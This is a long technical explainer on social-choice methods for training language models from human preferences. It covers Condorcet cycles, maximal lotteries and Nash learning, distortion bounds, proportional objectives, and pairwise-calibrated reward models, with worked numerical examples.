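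The guarantees can fail when comparisons have unequal lengths. Hollender and Kraiczy stated in their conference abstract that uniform coverage was enough to recover the guarantees, but their November 2026 version includes a counterexample with uniform directions, in which comparisons along one feature are slightly longer than those along the other. Two groups of nearly equal size want almost opposite things, so only a narrow range of directions pleases both. The uneven lengths tilt the fitted weights enough to reverse a preference in that range. A developer can fix this by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Lengths may also vary at random, as long as their distribution is the same in every direction.

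### How far real comparisons are from uniform

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the rescaled differences. If a few directions dominate, the developer can give more weight to comparisons in the other directions or collect more of them. Hollender and Kraiczy ran no experiments and did not measure any preference dataset.

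Lopsided data are not always a problem for a linear model. Rescaling the features or mixing them linearly changes neither the annotators' choices nor the lowest loss the model can reach, so it is enough that some such change would make the comparisons uniform. Differences that follow a multivariate normal distribution meet this condition even if they vary a hundred times more in one direction than in another, provided the developer doesn't penalise large weights or rescale each difference separately. Data that fall into a few clumps, like the points in the counterexamples, do not meet it.

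Real comparisons are probably clumped. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's responses to one prompt cluster around a few meanings and styles, so the differences between them should also take a limited number of forms. The reversals on the Habermas Machine data also suggest that at least one condition of the theorem fails there, though the cause could be annotators whose preferences aren't linear in the features, or too little data.

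More uniform coverage may be hard to achieve. A developer can compute a direction in feature space but may not be able to write two sensible responses that differ in exactly that direction. Reweighting helps only where some comparisons already exist, and where there are few, it also gives their labelling errors more weight. Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether the space of responses has any natural standard of uniformity. The repair for near-duplicates similarly requires someone to decide how far the space of possible responses extends.

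### What each rule requires of a developer

| Rule | What the developer must know or control | Fitting | Unanimity for the linear model | Pairwise-majority consistency for the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-label loss | the majority on each pair | ordinary training | can fail | yes |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | majorities and unanimous pairs, from annotators with linear preferences | many linear programs | yes | yes |
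| Slack method | majorities | one linear program | can fail without the corrections | yes, if the margin is small enough |
| Uniform comparisons | which pairs annotators compare | ordinary training | yes | can fail |

A developer with several labels per pair could easily adopt the majority-label loss, because it changes only the labels. Rescaling the differences is almost as easy for a reward model with a linear final layer. Uniform comparisons are the only option here that works with one label per pair, since the labels still average to the right shares. The two linear-programming methods need several labels per pair to identify the majorities, and the version of Copeland's rule that protects unanimous pairs needs enough labels to tell a unanimous preference from a large majority.

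All the guarantees for linear models also assume fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the final layer. A developer could finish ordinary training, freeze the network and refit only the last layer by one of these methods. The refitted layer would then satisfy the axioms that method guarantees, relative to those features. Richer features would let the layer produce more of the majority's rankings, but Dong and colleagues found that they can also separate responses whose majority preferences form a cycle.

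None of the researchers who proposed these rules trained a language model with them. The linear models of Nasipuri and colleagues come closest, but they only scored statements a language model had already written, and no policy learned from the scores. Whether fewer reversals in a reward model would noticeably change a chatbot's answers is therefore an open question. The reversals built from near-copies involve tiny gaps that would have little effect in the last stage of training, but among the seven responses, Detailed leads Balanced by 2.2 after training on majority labels. The published results of the Habermas Machine experiments include only how many pairs each model reversed, so the size of the gaps on real data is unknown.

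## Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Like ordinary training, the rules designed to satisfy the axioms still give each response one score, so they cannot represent a Condorcet cycle. Nash learning from human feedback uses no such scores and trains the policy directly on predictions of which of two responses people would prefer. The corresponding voting rule returns probabilities instead of a ranking.

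### What one score per response cannot express

Suppose ten annotators rank a new set of three responses. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, A, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. A then beats B by 70% to 30%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. The majorities form a Condorcet cycle even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

The Borda sums are 1.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.0 for C, so Bradley–Terry training with free scores ranks the responses A, C, B, with a gap of 0.13 between neighbours. That order matches only one of the three majorities, A over B. If the last stage of training optimizes strongly enough, the policy always gives A, although 60% of the annotators prefer C to A.

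In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the part of the log-odds of preferences that scores can express from the part they can't. Here the log-odds are 0.85 for A over B, and 0.41 for both B over C and C over A. Any table of log-odds splits uniquely into differences between scores and a cyclic remainder that averages to zero for each response across its rivals. In this example, the scores are 0.15 for A, 0 for C and −0.15 for B. The remainder is 0.55 in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A, so a reward model discards most of what these annotators prefer.

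Their preference model learns both parts, a score and a short vector for each response. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, it beat models that learn only one part, by 1.23% in the example they highlight. The gain is small, and they tested cyclic preferences only on synthetic data.

### How common cycles are

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that when no pair is tied, responses can be scored in agreement with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Checking every set of three responses is enough to tell whether a cycle exists. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle if C beats A, and A, C and D form one if A beats C. Longer cycles can be reduced to cycles of three in the same way.

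For three responses, they drew random shares for the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of draws. The chance rises quickly with the number of responses. If three annotators each rank the responses at random, any given three responses form a cycle with probability 12/216, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, and cycles in these groups are independent, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 responses it exceeds 99%. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators, the chance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

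The result extends to a model in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within a fixed range as the number of responses grows.

This model is a weak basis for expecting cycles in a large population. Under it, a random annotator prefers y to z with probability w(y)/(w(y) + w(z)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithms of the weights as scores, so the population's majority preferences have no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel ranks very many responses of similar quality, and chance decides the close contests. Completely random rankings have the same weakness, since every pair is an exact tie in the population. The theorem is good evidence that small panels will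 produce cyclic majority labels, but not that large groups of people with different values will produce them.

Liu and colleagues cite one study of real people, which found a cycle in a large electorate. They do not report how many cycles occur among language model responses. Many preference datasets cannot be used to count them, because they compare only two responses to each prompt and a cycle needs at least three.

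Language models can also produce cycles when they make the comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that their repeated choices seem inconsistent because they come from competing preference orderings, each of which may be consistent alone. Pooling choices made under different orderings can then create a cycle, as pooling the ten annotators' choices does. This could affect methods such as Constitutional AI, where a language model supplies the training comparisons.

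### The maximal lottery

When majority preferences form a cycle, every response loses to some other response. A voting rule can pick one of them anyway, or it can choose a probability distribution over responses. In the 1960s, the mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed a rule that chooses a distribution, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s under the name *maximal lottery*.

Write M(y, z) for the majority margin, P(y, z) − P(z, y), which is 0.4 for A over B in the cycle. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution q,

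Σ_y Σ_z p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z) ≥ 0

If one response comes from p and another from q, then on average at least as many annotators prefer the one from p.

A simple game shows why such a distribution always exists. Two players each secretly pick a response, and the player whose response loses the vote pays the other the margin. Both players have the same options, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither can guarantee a profit. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each can guarantee not to lose on average by choosing at random with the right probabilities. Those probabilities are a maximal lottery. If both players use them, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

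In the cycle, the lottery's average margins against a rival who always plays one response are

- against A: 0.2 · p(C) − 0.4 · p(B)
- against B: 0.4 · p(A) − 0.2 · p(C)
- against C: 0.2 · p(B) − 0.2 · p(A)

A maximal lottery's expected margin against each response can't be negative. Here, only probabilities of 25% for A, 25% for B and 50% for C meet this condition, and they make all three margins zero. Borda's rule picks A every time. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A's large win over B raises C's probability.

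Ranking a response higher can lower its probability in the lottery. Suppose the annotator who ranks the responses C, B, A moves A up to second place. A now beats B by 80% to 20%, and the lottery becomes 20% for A, 20% for B and 60% for C, which lowers A's probability. The change also makes C, the annotator's favourite, more likely, so they would gain by misreporting their view of A and B.

In the running example, the lottery puts all its probability on A. A beats both rivals by a margin of 0.2, so any player who sometimes picks something else loses on average to one who always picks A. The same reasoning applies to every Condorcet winner, so the rule satisfies Condorcet consistency and majority consistency. It also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then y does at least as well as z against every rival and strictly better against z itself, so a lottery that sometimes picks z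 loses on average to one that picks y in its place.

### What the lottery does with a third response

Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic version of Arrow's independence condition. This claim relies on a theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, in which voters compare lotteries as well as single candidates. Under some technical assumptions, only one collective ranking of lotteries treats all voters alike, respects unanimity and satisfies independence, and the maximal lottery is at the top.

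The collective comparison between two lotteries over A and B then depends only on how people compare A with B. The lottery the rule chooses can still depend on a third response. If the developer deletes C from the cycle, A's probability rises from 25% to 100% and B's falls from 25% to zero. If one response is a Condorcet winner, as in the running example, deleting C or any other losing response doesn't change the result.

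Exact duplicates are harmless too, because copies share the probability that the original had. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can matter, however close they are. Suppose A beats B by 51% to 49%, so the lottery always picks A. The developer then adds B′, a rewording of B that loses to B by 51% to 49% and beats A by the same margin. The three answers now form an evenly balanced cycle, and A's probability drops to a third. Because the margins are so small, annotators lose little on average, but users would see a very different mix of answers.

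### Training a policy against itself

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. The objective is then

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where P(π beats π′) is the chance that a response from policy π beats one from a rival policy π′. Because M equals 2P − 1 when ties count as half a win for each side, maximising the worst-case win rate is the same as maximising the worst-case margin. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove on this basis that Nash learning returns the maximal lottery, provided that the policy can be any distribution and nothing penalises drift from the starting model. The result also holds if annotators who like two responses equally pick one at random.

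There are too many possible responses to solve the game directly, so developers approximate the solution by self-play. In the version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is its average predicted win rate against the others. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and the process repeats. Each reward is a Borda score computed against other responses from the current policy.

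In the cycle, when the policy gives each response a third of the time, the win rates are 53% for A, 50% for C and 47% for B, so training first favours A. Once the policy gives A half the time, B 20% and C 30%, C has the highest win rate, at 53%, and training shifts towards C. The policy can keep circling, but under suitable update rules its average over all rounds approaches the maximal lottery, so the algorithm returns an equal mixture of the policies from every round.

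### Experiments with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. The task was to name a favourite colour from red, blue and green. Each dataset had 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population. They trained one copy of the model by ordinary RLHF and another by self-play.

| Simulated population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
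| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | red almost always | blue almost always |
| The same people, without green | blue almost always | blue almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form an even cycle | green every time | about a third each |

The first population has the preferences of the running example, with blue as A. In the cycle, all three colours have equal Borda scores, so which one RLHF chose depended on small chance differences in training.

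The experiment confirms the theory under conditions close to its assumptions. The researchers used no drift penalty, and they looked up the vote shares in the data instead of training a preference model. To keep the policy from dropping a colour too early, they drew a tenth of each batch uniformly from the three words.

They describe two earlier studies on more realistic text, both of which trained models to write summaries. In one, Munos and colleagues found that preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and that Nash learning outperformed their RLHF baseline. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries. The better summaries may come from more accurate predictions of people's choices rather than from a better voting rule.

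### What the drift penalty changes

In practice, Nash learning penalises both players for moving away from the starting model π₀. Each player's payoff is its win rate minus τ times its own divergence from π₀. The best reply to a rival π′ gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(win rate of y against π′ / τ). At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(win rate of y against π / τ)

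This is the formula for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), except that Nash learning takes the win rate against the policy that training produces instead of a fixed distribution of alternatives. The table compares the two methods on the running example, starting from equal probabilities.

| Penalty τ | Nash learning: A / B / C | IPO: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% / 37% / 27% | 35% / 38% / 27% |
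| 0.1 | 64% / 31% / 5% | 33% / 65% / 2% |
| 0.02 | 98.7% / 0.8% / 0.5% | 3% / 97% / 0% |

With a heavy penalty the methods hardly differ, and both give B slightly more often than A. As the penalty shrinks, IPO moves towards B and Nash learning towards A. Nash learning gives B more often than A as long as C makes up more than a fifth of the policy's responses, the same threshold that decides the Borda winner. Training reduces C's share, which falls below a fifth when τ is below about 0.43, and A then becomes the most likely response.

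Condorcet consistency therefore holds only as the penalty approaches zero. The penalty also breaks the strict unanimity guarantee, because C still appears 5% of the time at τ = 0.1 although everyone prefers B to it. If the starting model rarely produced the Condorcet winner, the penalty would have to be even smaller for that response to become common.

### What an imperfect preference model changes

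A preference model learns from limited data, so its predictions differ from the true shares. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how much error Nash learning can tolerate without a drift penalty. They replace each share P(y, z) in the game with a function of it and work out which functions preserve the guarantees.

Nash learning is Condorcet consistent as long as the preference model's predictions fall on the correct side of 50% for every pair and equal 50% when a response faces itself. Predicting 90% where the true share is 55% doesn't affect this property. RLHF is sensitive to such errors because an exaggerated share changes a response's average. The correct side of 50% is still hard to predict for nearly even pairs, which is also a problem for majority labels. A preference model with limited capacity may also predict the wrong side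 for pairs that every annotator agrees on, as reward models do.

If there is no Condorcet winner, a natural substitute is the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. Smith consistency requires the policy to give only responses from this group. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that this requirement suits language models better than Condorcet consistency. They argue that no single summary of the French Revolution will beat every other, but there may be a set of good summaries that each beat every summary outside the set.

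Smith consistency also requires the preference model's predicted probabilities that y beats z and that z beats y to add up to 100%. A network that takes two responses as ordered input may not satisfy this, and Shi and colleagues note that several current preference models do not guarantee it.

When a preference model's predictions depend on the order of the responses, training can select a response that loses to every other. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, and a fourth response, D, narrowly loses to each of them. For each pair in the cycle, the model predicts a 55% chance of winning for the winner when it comes first, but only 20% for the loser when it comes first. For D against any of the others, it predicts 49%. All these predictions are on the correct side of 50%. A policy that mixes A, B and C equally has a predicted win rate of 42% against any one of them, while a policy that always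 gives D has a predicted win rate of at least 49% against any response. The training objective therefore selects D. Averaging the predictions from both orders, after converting them to the probability that the same response wins, would prevent this.

Smith consistency may also exclude very little. Liu and colleagues note that under some random models, with many responses, the Smith set almost certainly contains every response. The equilibrium can give zero probability to responses in the Smith set. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but the lottery gives three of them equal probability and the fourth none.

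### Measuring welfare instead of axioms

Condorcet consistency is a reason to prefer Nash learning only for someone who thinks that majorities should decide. *Distortion of AI Alignment* compares the methods by average utility instead. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang assume that each user i has a utility u_i(y) between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses between two responses with probability

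P(i prefers y to z) = σ(η · (u_i(y) − u_i(z)))

η measures how sharply choices follow utilities. At η = 0 everyone chooses at random, and at large η people almost always choose what they like better. A user who would pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time has η ≈ 4.6. The developer must choose a policy from anonymous comparisons alone. *Distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the chosen policy, in the population for which this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy.

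With unlimited comparisons and no drift limit, the worst-case results are as follows.

| Policy | Distortion for large η | Bounds at η ≈ 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda winner (RLHF and DPO) | between about η and order η² | above 2.34, at most 5.5 |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | about η/2 | 2.34 |
| Best possible from one anonymous comparison per user | about η/2 | 2.34 |

The proof for Nash learning is short. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, with a slope of ¼, and flattens towards the ends. Let ℓ be the average slope between 0 and η, which is (σ(η) − ½)/η. Straight lines with these two slopes bound the curve, and averaging over users gives

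P(y, z) − ½ ≤ η · (¼ · U(y) − ℓ · U(z))

where U is average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Putting that policy in place of z makes the left side at least zero, so the best average utility is at most ¼/ℓ times that of the Nash policy. This ratio is

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

The proof for the Borda winner has to use the inequality twice, to compare both the winner and the best response with the average rival, so the ratio is squared. The squared bound may be higher than the true worst case, but the Borda winner provably cannot match the Nash bound.

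### Why no rule can do better, and what the worst case means

The limit comes from populations whose comparisons don't reveal which response has the highest average utility. In one example with η ≈ 4.6, about 30% of users have utility 1 for response A and 0 for every other response. The other 70% have utility 0 for A and 0.2 for each of many other responses. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses against it about 71% of the time, so every comparison is an even split overall. A's average utility is 0.30 and that of every other response is 0.14, but the comparison data doesn't distinguish A from the others. With many responses, a rule will almost certainly choose one of the others, whose average utility is lower by a factor of 2.2, close to the bound of 2.34.

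As with the Pell Grant example, a minority cares strongly and a majority mildly. A distortion of 2.34 means that, given enough data, Nash learning achieves at least about 43% of the possible welfare for every population under these assumptions. Many populations would give a ratio near 1, and the bounds do not determine which method does better on a particular population. The ratio also requires a meaningful zero of utility, and the model excludes negative utilities, so it cannot represent a response that leaves someone worse off than having no answer.

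If a response loses to every other response by majority, Borda's rule and maximal lotteries both give it at most an equal share of the probability. Collecting two or more comparisons from each user does not help any rule with this property. A rule that uses the correlations between one person's answers might do better, because in the example people who choose A over one rival nearly always choose it over the next.

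### Distortion when the policy must stay close to the starting model

The difference between the methods grows when training limits how far a policy can drift from the starting model. The fair benchmark is then the best policy within that limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee for every starting model, drift limit and way of sampling the pairs, because both players face the same limit, so the benchmark policy is one of the rivals that the Nash policy must match. The guarantee against policies that drift no further than the trained one also holds when training uses the usual penalty on drift instead of a limit.

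RLHF loses its guarantee, as an example adapted from the paper shows. Suppose 4% of users have utility 1 for response B and 0 for everything else, while the other 96% have utility 1 for C, 0.22 for A and 0 for B. Suppose also that 99% of the sampled responses in the comparison data are C, with η ≈ 4.6 as before. C beats both A and B with more than 95% of votes, but B gets 4.9% against C and A gets only 4.6%. Because nearly all comparisons involve C, Bradley–Terry training scores B above A, although 70% of choices between the two favour A.

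This would not matter if the policy could always give C. But suppose the starting model almost never produces C and gives A and B equally often. A policy that must stay close to the starting model can then shift probability between A and B but hardly towards C. RLHF shifts it to B, which has an average utility of 0.04, and Nash learning shifts it to A, which has 0.21. As η grows, the worst such ratio for RLHF grows exponentially.

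The example depends on a severe mismatch between the compared responses and the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when they match. They also show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any η if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

The chatbot leaderboard LMArena fits Bradley–Terry scores to its votes, so its top model is subject to the same worst-case losses. The site also deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws from one distribution.

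### Objections to Nash learning

The most practical objection is the amount of computation required. A reward model evaluates each response separately, so ranking eight responses takes eight passes. A preference model that evaluates responses in pairs needs 28, and this number grows quadratically with the number of responses. Huang and colleagues avoid this by computing a score and a vector for each response once, then combining them with simple arithmetic, but the length of the vector limits which cycles the model can represent. Self-play also requires fresh responses as the policy changes, whereas DPO trains on a fixed dataset.

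A stranger feature is that answers can be random. In the cycle, two users who send the same question may get different answers, and a majority would have preferred another answer to whichever one a user gets. Liu and colleagues regard this variety as an advantage, since a model that always gives one answer to a question of opinion suppresses the others. Variety seems reasonable for a poem or a political question, but a patient who asks about a medicine should not get a randomly chosen answer. On factual questions, a cycle among annotators is more likely to come from mistakes than from values, and a developer would do better to collect more careful judgments.

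The lottery also protects minorities less than its randomness suggests, because it mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% prefer the only alternative, Nash learning without a drift penalty always produces the majority's response. In the running example, the two annotators who rank A last always get A, whereas Borda's rule would give them their first choice and everyone else their second.

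Even in a cycle, the lottery's probabilities are not proportional to the number of supporters. Four of the ten annotators put A first, two put B first and four put C first, but the lottery gives A 25%, B 25% and C 50%. Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoffs does not solve this in general. No payoff that is a smooth function of the majority shares makes the equilibrium always match a chosen target, such as the probabilities that Bradley–Terry scores imply. Giving each group of annotators a probability proportional to its size requires a different objective.

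## Objectives that give groups a proportional share

Between two responses, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries all follow the majority, so a policy strongly optimized for any of them gives no probability to the response a 40% minority prefers. People are often closely split on questions of opinion. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that 56.8% of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, have no clear majority answer. Two existing methods still put too much probability on one option.

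Proportional methods aim for a policy that gives each group's favourite response with probability roughly equal to the group's share of the annotators. In the running example, the policy would give A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C never. This target is random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn annotator decides. It is hard to reach because comparison data do not record how many annotators like each response best.

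### Inferring group sizes from pairwise shares

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that ordinary comparisons still limit how large each group can be. Anyone who likes y best prefers it to every rival. The share of such people therefore can't exceed y's win rate against any rival, including the one it does worst against. Call that lowest win rate u(y). The method gives each response a probability proportional to its limit:

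π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z)

In the running example, A's lowest win rate is 60%, B's is 40% (against A) and C's is zero (against B). These rates are upper limits on the group shares. Since the limits and the shares both add up to 100%, each share must equal its limit. The method therefore returns the exact group shares of 60%, 40% and 0%.

It does less well on the ten annotators whose majority preferences form a cycle. Their limits of 40% for A, 30% for B and 40% for C add up to 110%. The policy gives A 36%, B 27% and C 36%, while the true shares of annotators who rank them first are 40%, 20% and 40%.

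Some pairwise comparison data make it impossible to identify the groups. If one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, they split evenly on every pair. The same happens if the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B. Kim and colleagues' method gives each response a third of the probability in both cases, although nobody ranks B top in the first case and nobody ranks A top in the second.

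The same construction limits every method that uses only pairwise shares. With M responses and an even split on every pair, any policy gives some response at most 1/M. That response could be the favourite of half the annotators, so no method can guarantee a group more than 2/M of its proper share. Kim and colleagues' method always achieves this much. The limits for any two responses y and z are at most P(y, z) and P(z, y), which add up to 1, so all M limits add up to at most M/2. The method divides each limit by their sum, which leaves each group at least 2/M of its proper share. With a thousand possible responses, the guarantee is only 0.2% of the proper share. However, the developer can compute the actual sum from the data to find the guarantee in a particular case.

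### Four axioms and a sharpness setting

The method is monotonic: if an annotator moves a response up their ranking, its limit cannot fall and its rivals' limits cannot rise, so its probability never drops. Maximal lotteries lack this property. The method also satisfies unanimity, because if everyone prefers y to z, z has a limit of zero and the policy never gives it.

Kim and colleagues add two axioms. *Population-proportional alignment* requires the policy to give every group's favourite a probability of at least some positive fraction of the group's share of the population. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries violate it because they can give a large group's favourite zero probability.

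*Population-bounded manipulability* limits how much a group can raise the probability of its favourite response, y, by lying. The group already ranks y first, so lying cannot raise u(y). Everyone else still supports their own favourites, whose values of u must add up to at least 1 − w, where w is the group's share. The probability of y therefore can't exceed u(y) / (u(y) + 1 − w), which is at most (1 + w)/2. In the running example, this bound is 60% for A and 40% for B, the same as the honest result, so neither group can gain by lying about its favourite. Under Borda's rule, two of the annotators who like A best could make A win by lying about C. The axiom does not cover other reasons to lie, such as reducing the probability of a response that an annotator hates.

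The method remains vulnerable to near-duplicates. If the developer adds an exact copy of B, and annotators split evenly between the copies, each copy has a limit of 40% and A's is still 60%. The policy then gives A 43% of the time and B's text 57%. With ten copies, B's text appears 87% of the time. Because paraphrases are common, this is a serious problem unless the developer first groups paraphrases together.

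No rule can guarantee each group a share and also always choose a Condorcet winner. For developers who want something in between, Kim and colleagues offer a sharper version:

π(y) ∝ u(y) · e^(κ·u(y))

At κ = 0 this is the proportional method. The original symbol for κ is β, which is unrelated to the β of the drift penalty. In the running example, κ = 5 gives A 80% of the time and κ = 20 gives it 99%. As κ grows, the policy settles on the response with the highest limit. A Condorcet winner always has the highest limit, since its lowest win rate is above 50% and every other response loses to it.

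### Experiments with films and language models

Kim and colleagues first used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons at a time. They measured how often each policy's choice beat a randomly chosen film. They also measured proportionality, which they defined as the lowest ratio, across all films, of the policy's probability of choosing a film to the share of people who liked that film best. RLHF's choice won 77.8% of the time and Nash learning's 77.1%, but both policies had a proportionality of zero. The proportional method's choice won 59.9% of the time, with a proportionality of 0.49. The method's upper limits on the films' shares averaged 0.189 and so added up to about 3.8, which guaranteed a proportionality of only 0.26.

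In another experiment, when one group at a time misreported its preferences, its favourite gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but less than 0.1 under the proportional method with κ = 1.

For language models, they trained the three-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. One task was to name a favourite colour out of ten, with 1,000 simulated evaluators. The other tasks used 52,000 general instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared responses on behalf of groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The win rate in the table is measured against the original model.

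| Task | Measure | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 61.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| Colours | Proportionality | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 76.1% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Expertise | Proportionality | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 84.0% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| Style | Proportionality | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The colour task shows the expected trade-off, but even at κ = 0 at least one colour appeared less than a tenth as often as its supporters' share warranted. On the expertise task, the method was barely more proportional than DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise from GPT-4.1, which also sorted the trained models' outputs into groups. The language-model tests used no human preferences, and the researchers call them initial evidence.

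### Three axioms for probabilities

Xiao and colleagues, who proved the consistency result for single labels, also proposed axioms for the probabilities a trained model should have.

Their first, *preference matching*, applies when some set of probabilities p reproduces every vote share:

p(y) / (p(y) + p(z)) = P(y, z) for every pair

The rule must then return those probabilities. They exist exactly when the Bradley–Terry model fits the shares perfectly, and p(y) is then proportional to e^r(y). Standard reward modelling recovers the scores r(y) and so satisfies the axiom, but the last stage of training can still distort these proportions. If preferences between two responses split 60 to 40 and the starting model is uniform, β = 1 gives 60% and 40%, but β = 5 gives 88% and 12%. Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing the drift penalty with a reward for variety, set so that the policy is proportional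 to e^r(y).

*Preference equivalence* requires equal probabilities for responses in symmetric positions in the votes. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each response should appear a third of the time. Reward modelling satisfies this too, because such responses have equal Borda scores. The published definition is looser than its examples because it requires only that swapping two responses give an equivalent set of rankings. This is always true, since swapping them back restores the original. A workable version would require some relabelling that turns one response into the other and leaves the set of rankings unchanged.

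The third axiom, *group preference matching*, applies to shares that no Bradley–Terry scores can fit. It requires dividing the annotators into groups that the model does fit and averaging the groups' matching probabilities, weighted by group size. A single annotator can always form a group, with nearly all the probability on their favourite, so averaging over single annotators gives random dictatorship.

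Reward modelling fails this axiom. In the running example at β = 1, it gives A, B and C shares of 38%, 51% and 11% instead of the target 60%, 40% and 0%. The loss balances errors over all rivals, so B's unanimous win over C raises B's score, even though that win is not evidence of how many people like B best.

The target can depend on how the annotators are grouped, although Xiao and colleagues state that it doesn't. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, C, B and another ranks them B, C, A. If they are treated separately, A and B get half the probability each. If they are treated as one group, they split evenly on every pair, so the matching probabilities are a third each. The proof assumes that a group's matching probabilities are the average of its members', which is false here. The example also shows that preference matching conflicts with random dictatorship, since C, everyone's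 second choice, gets a third of the probability under preference matching and none under random dictatorship.

A developer who chooses random dictatorship could use Xiao and colleagues' modified loss, which replaces each vote share P(y, z) with p(y) / (p(y) + p(z)), where p is the share of annotators who rank a response first. This requires knowing annotators' first choices among all the responses. Xiao and colleagues did not test the loss.

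### Several reward models in place of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* preserves the full disagreement among annotators by training several reward models, each with a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score a response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer then trains one policy for each reward model.

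Only one set of models works for the running example. Every model must rank B above C, which leaves the rankings ABC, BAC and BCA. Since A beats B as often as it beats C, 60% of the time, BAC has no weight. The set therefore has one model with the majority's ranking, weighted 60%, and one with the minority's ranking, weighted 40%. The models reproduce both groups' rankings even though the data contain no annotator names.

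Several sets of rankings usually fit the same pairwise preferences equally well. When every pair splits evenly, the set containing A > B > C and C > B > A is calibrated, and so is the set containing B > A > C and C > A > B. The first set leads to policies that favour A and C, the second to policies that favour B and C. Calibration on pairs therefore does not guarantee that each response appears in proportion to the share of people who like it best.

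A small set of reward models is enough for approximate calibration, provided that some reward model can reproduce each annotator's preferences. Suppose k annotators are picked at random and each one's reward model gets a weight of 1/k. If a share P of all annotators prefer one response in a pair, the share of models that prefer it differs from P by a squared error of P(1 − P)/k on average, which is at most 1/(4k). Some choice of annotators must do at least as well as the average, so 25 models suffice for a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. However, the researchers prove that no fast algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, unless P = NP.

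They also prove that a developer can remove models with extreme views with a limited loss of calibration. A model counts as extreme if its rate of disagreement with annotators exceeds some multiple of the lowest rate any model could achieve, plus a margin. The multiple must be at least three to guarantee that at most half the weight is on extreme models. On MultiPref, 63% of annotators side with the majority on the average pair, so even a model that always follows the majority disagrees with them 37% of the time. Three times 37% is more than 100%, so no model could count as extreme and the guarantee has no effect there.

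The researchers trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. Each new model learned from the errors left by the earlier ones. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one side could, and the gains tapered off after about six.

That is a low bar, because always predicting an even split has a lower error than the best single model whenever the average majority share is below 75%. A single model of this kind predicts 100% on every pair, so if the majority share is p, its squared error is at least (1 − p)². An even split has an error of (p − ½)², which is lower by ¾ − p. The average majority share was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2. Any reward model paired with its exact opposite predicts an even split, so two models that had learned nothing would pass the test on both datasets.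 The results on the other two datasets, where the averages were 76% and 84%, are better evidence. The researchers also found that the models ranked new responses differently from one another, but did not train a policy on any of them.

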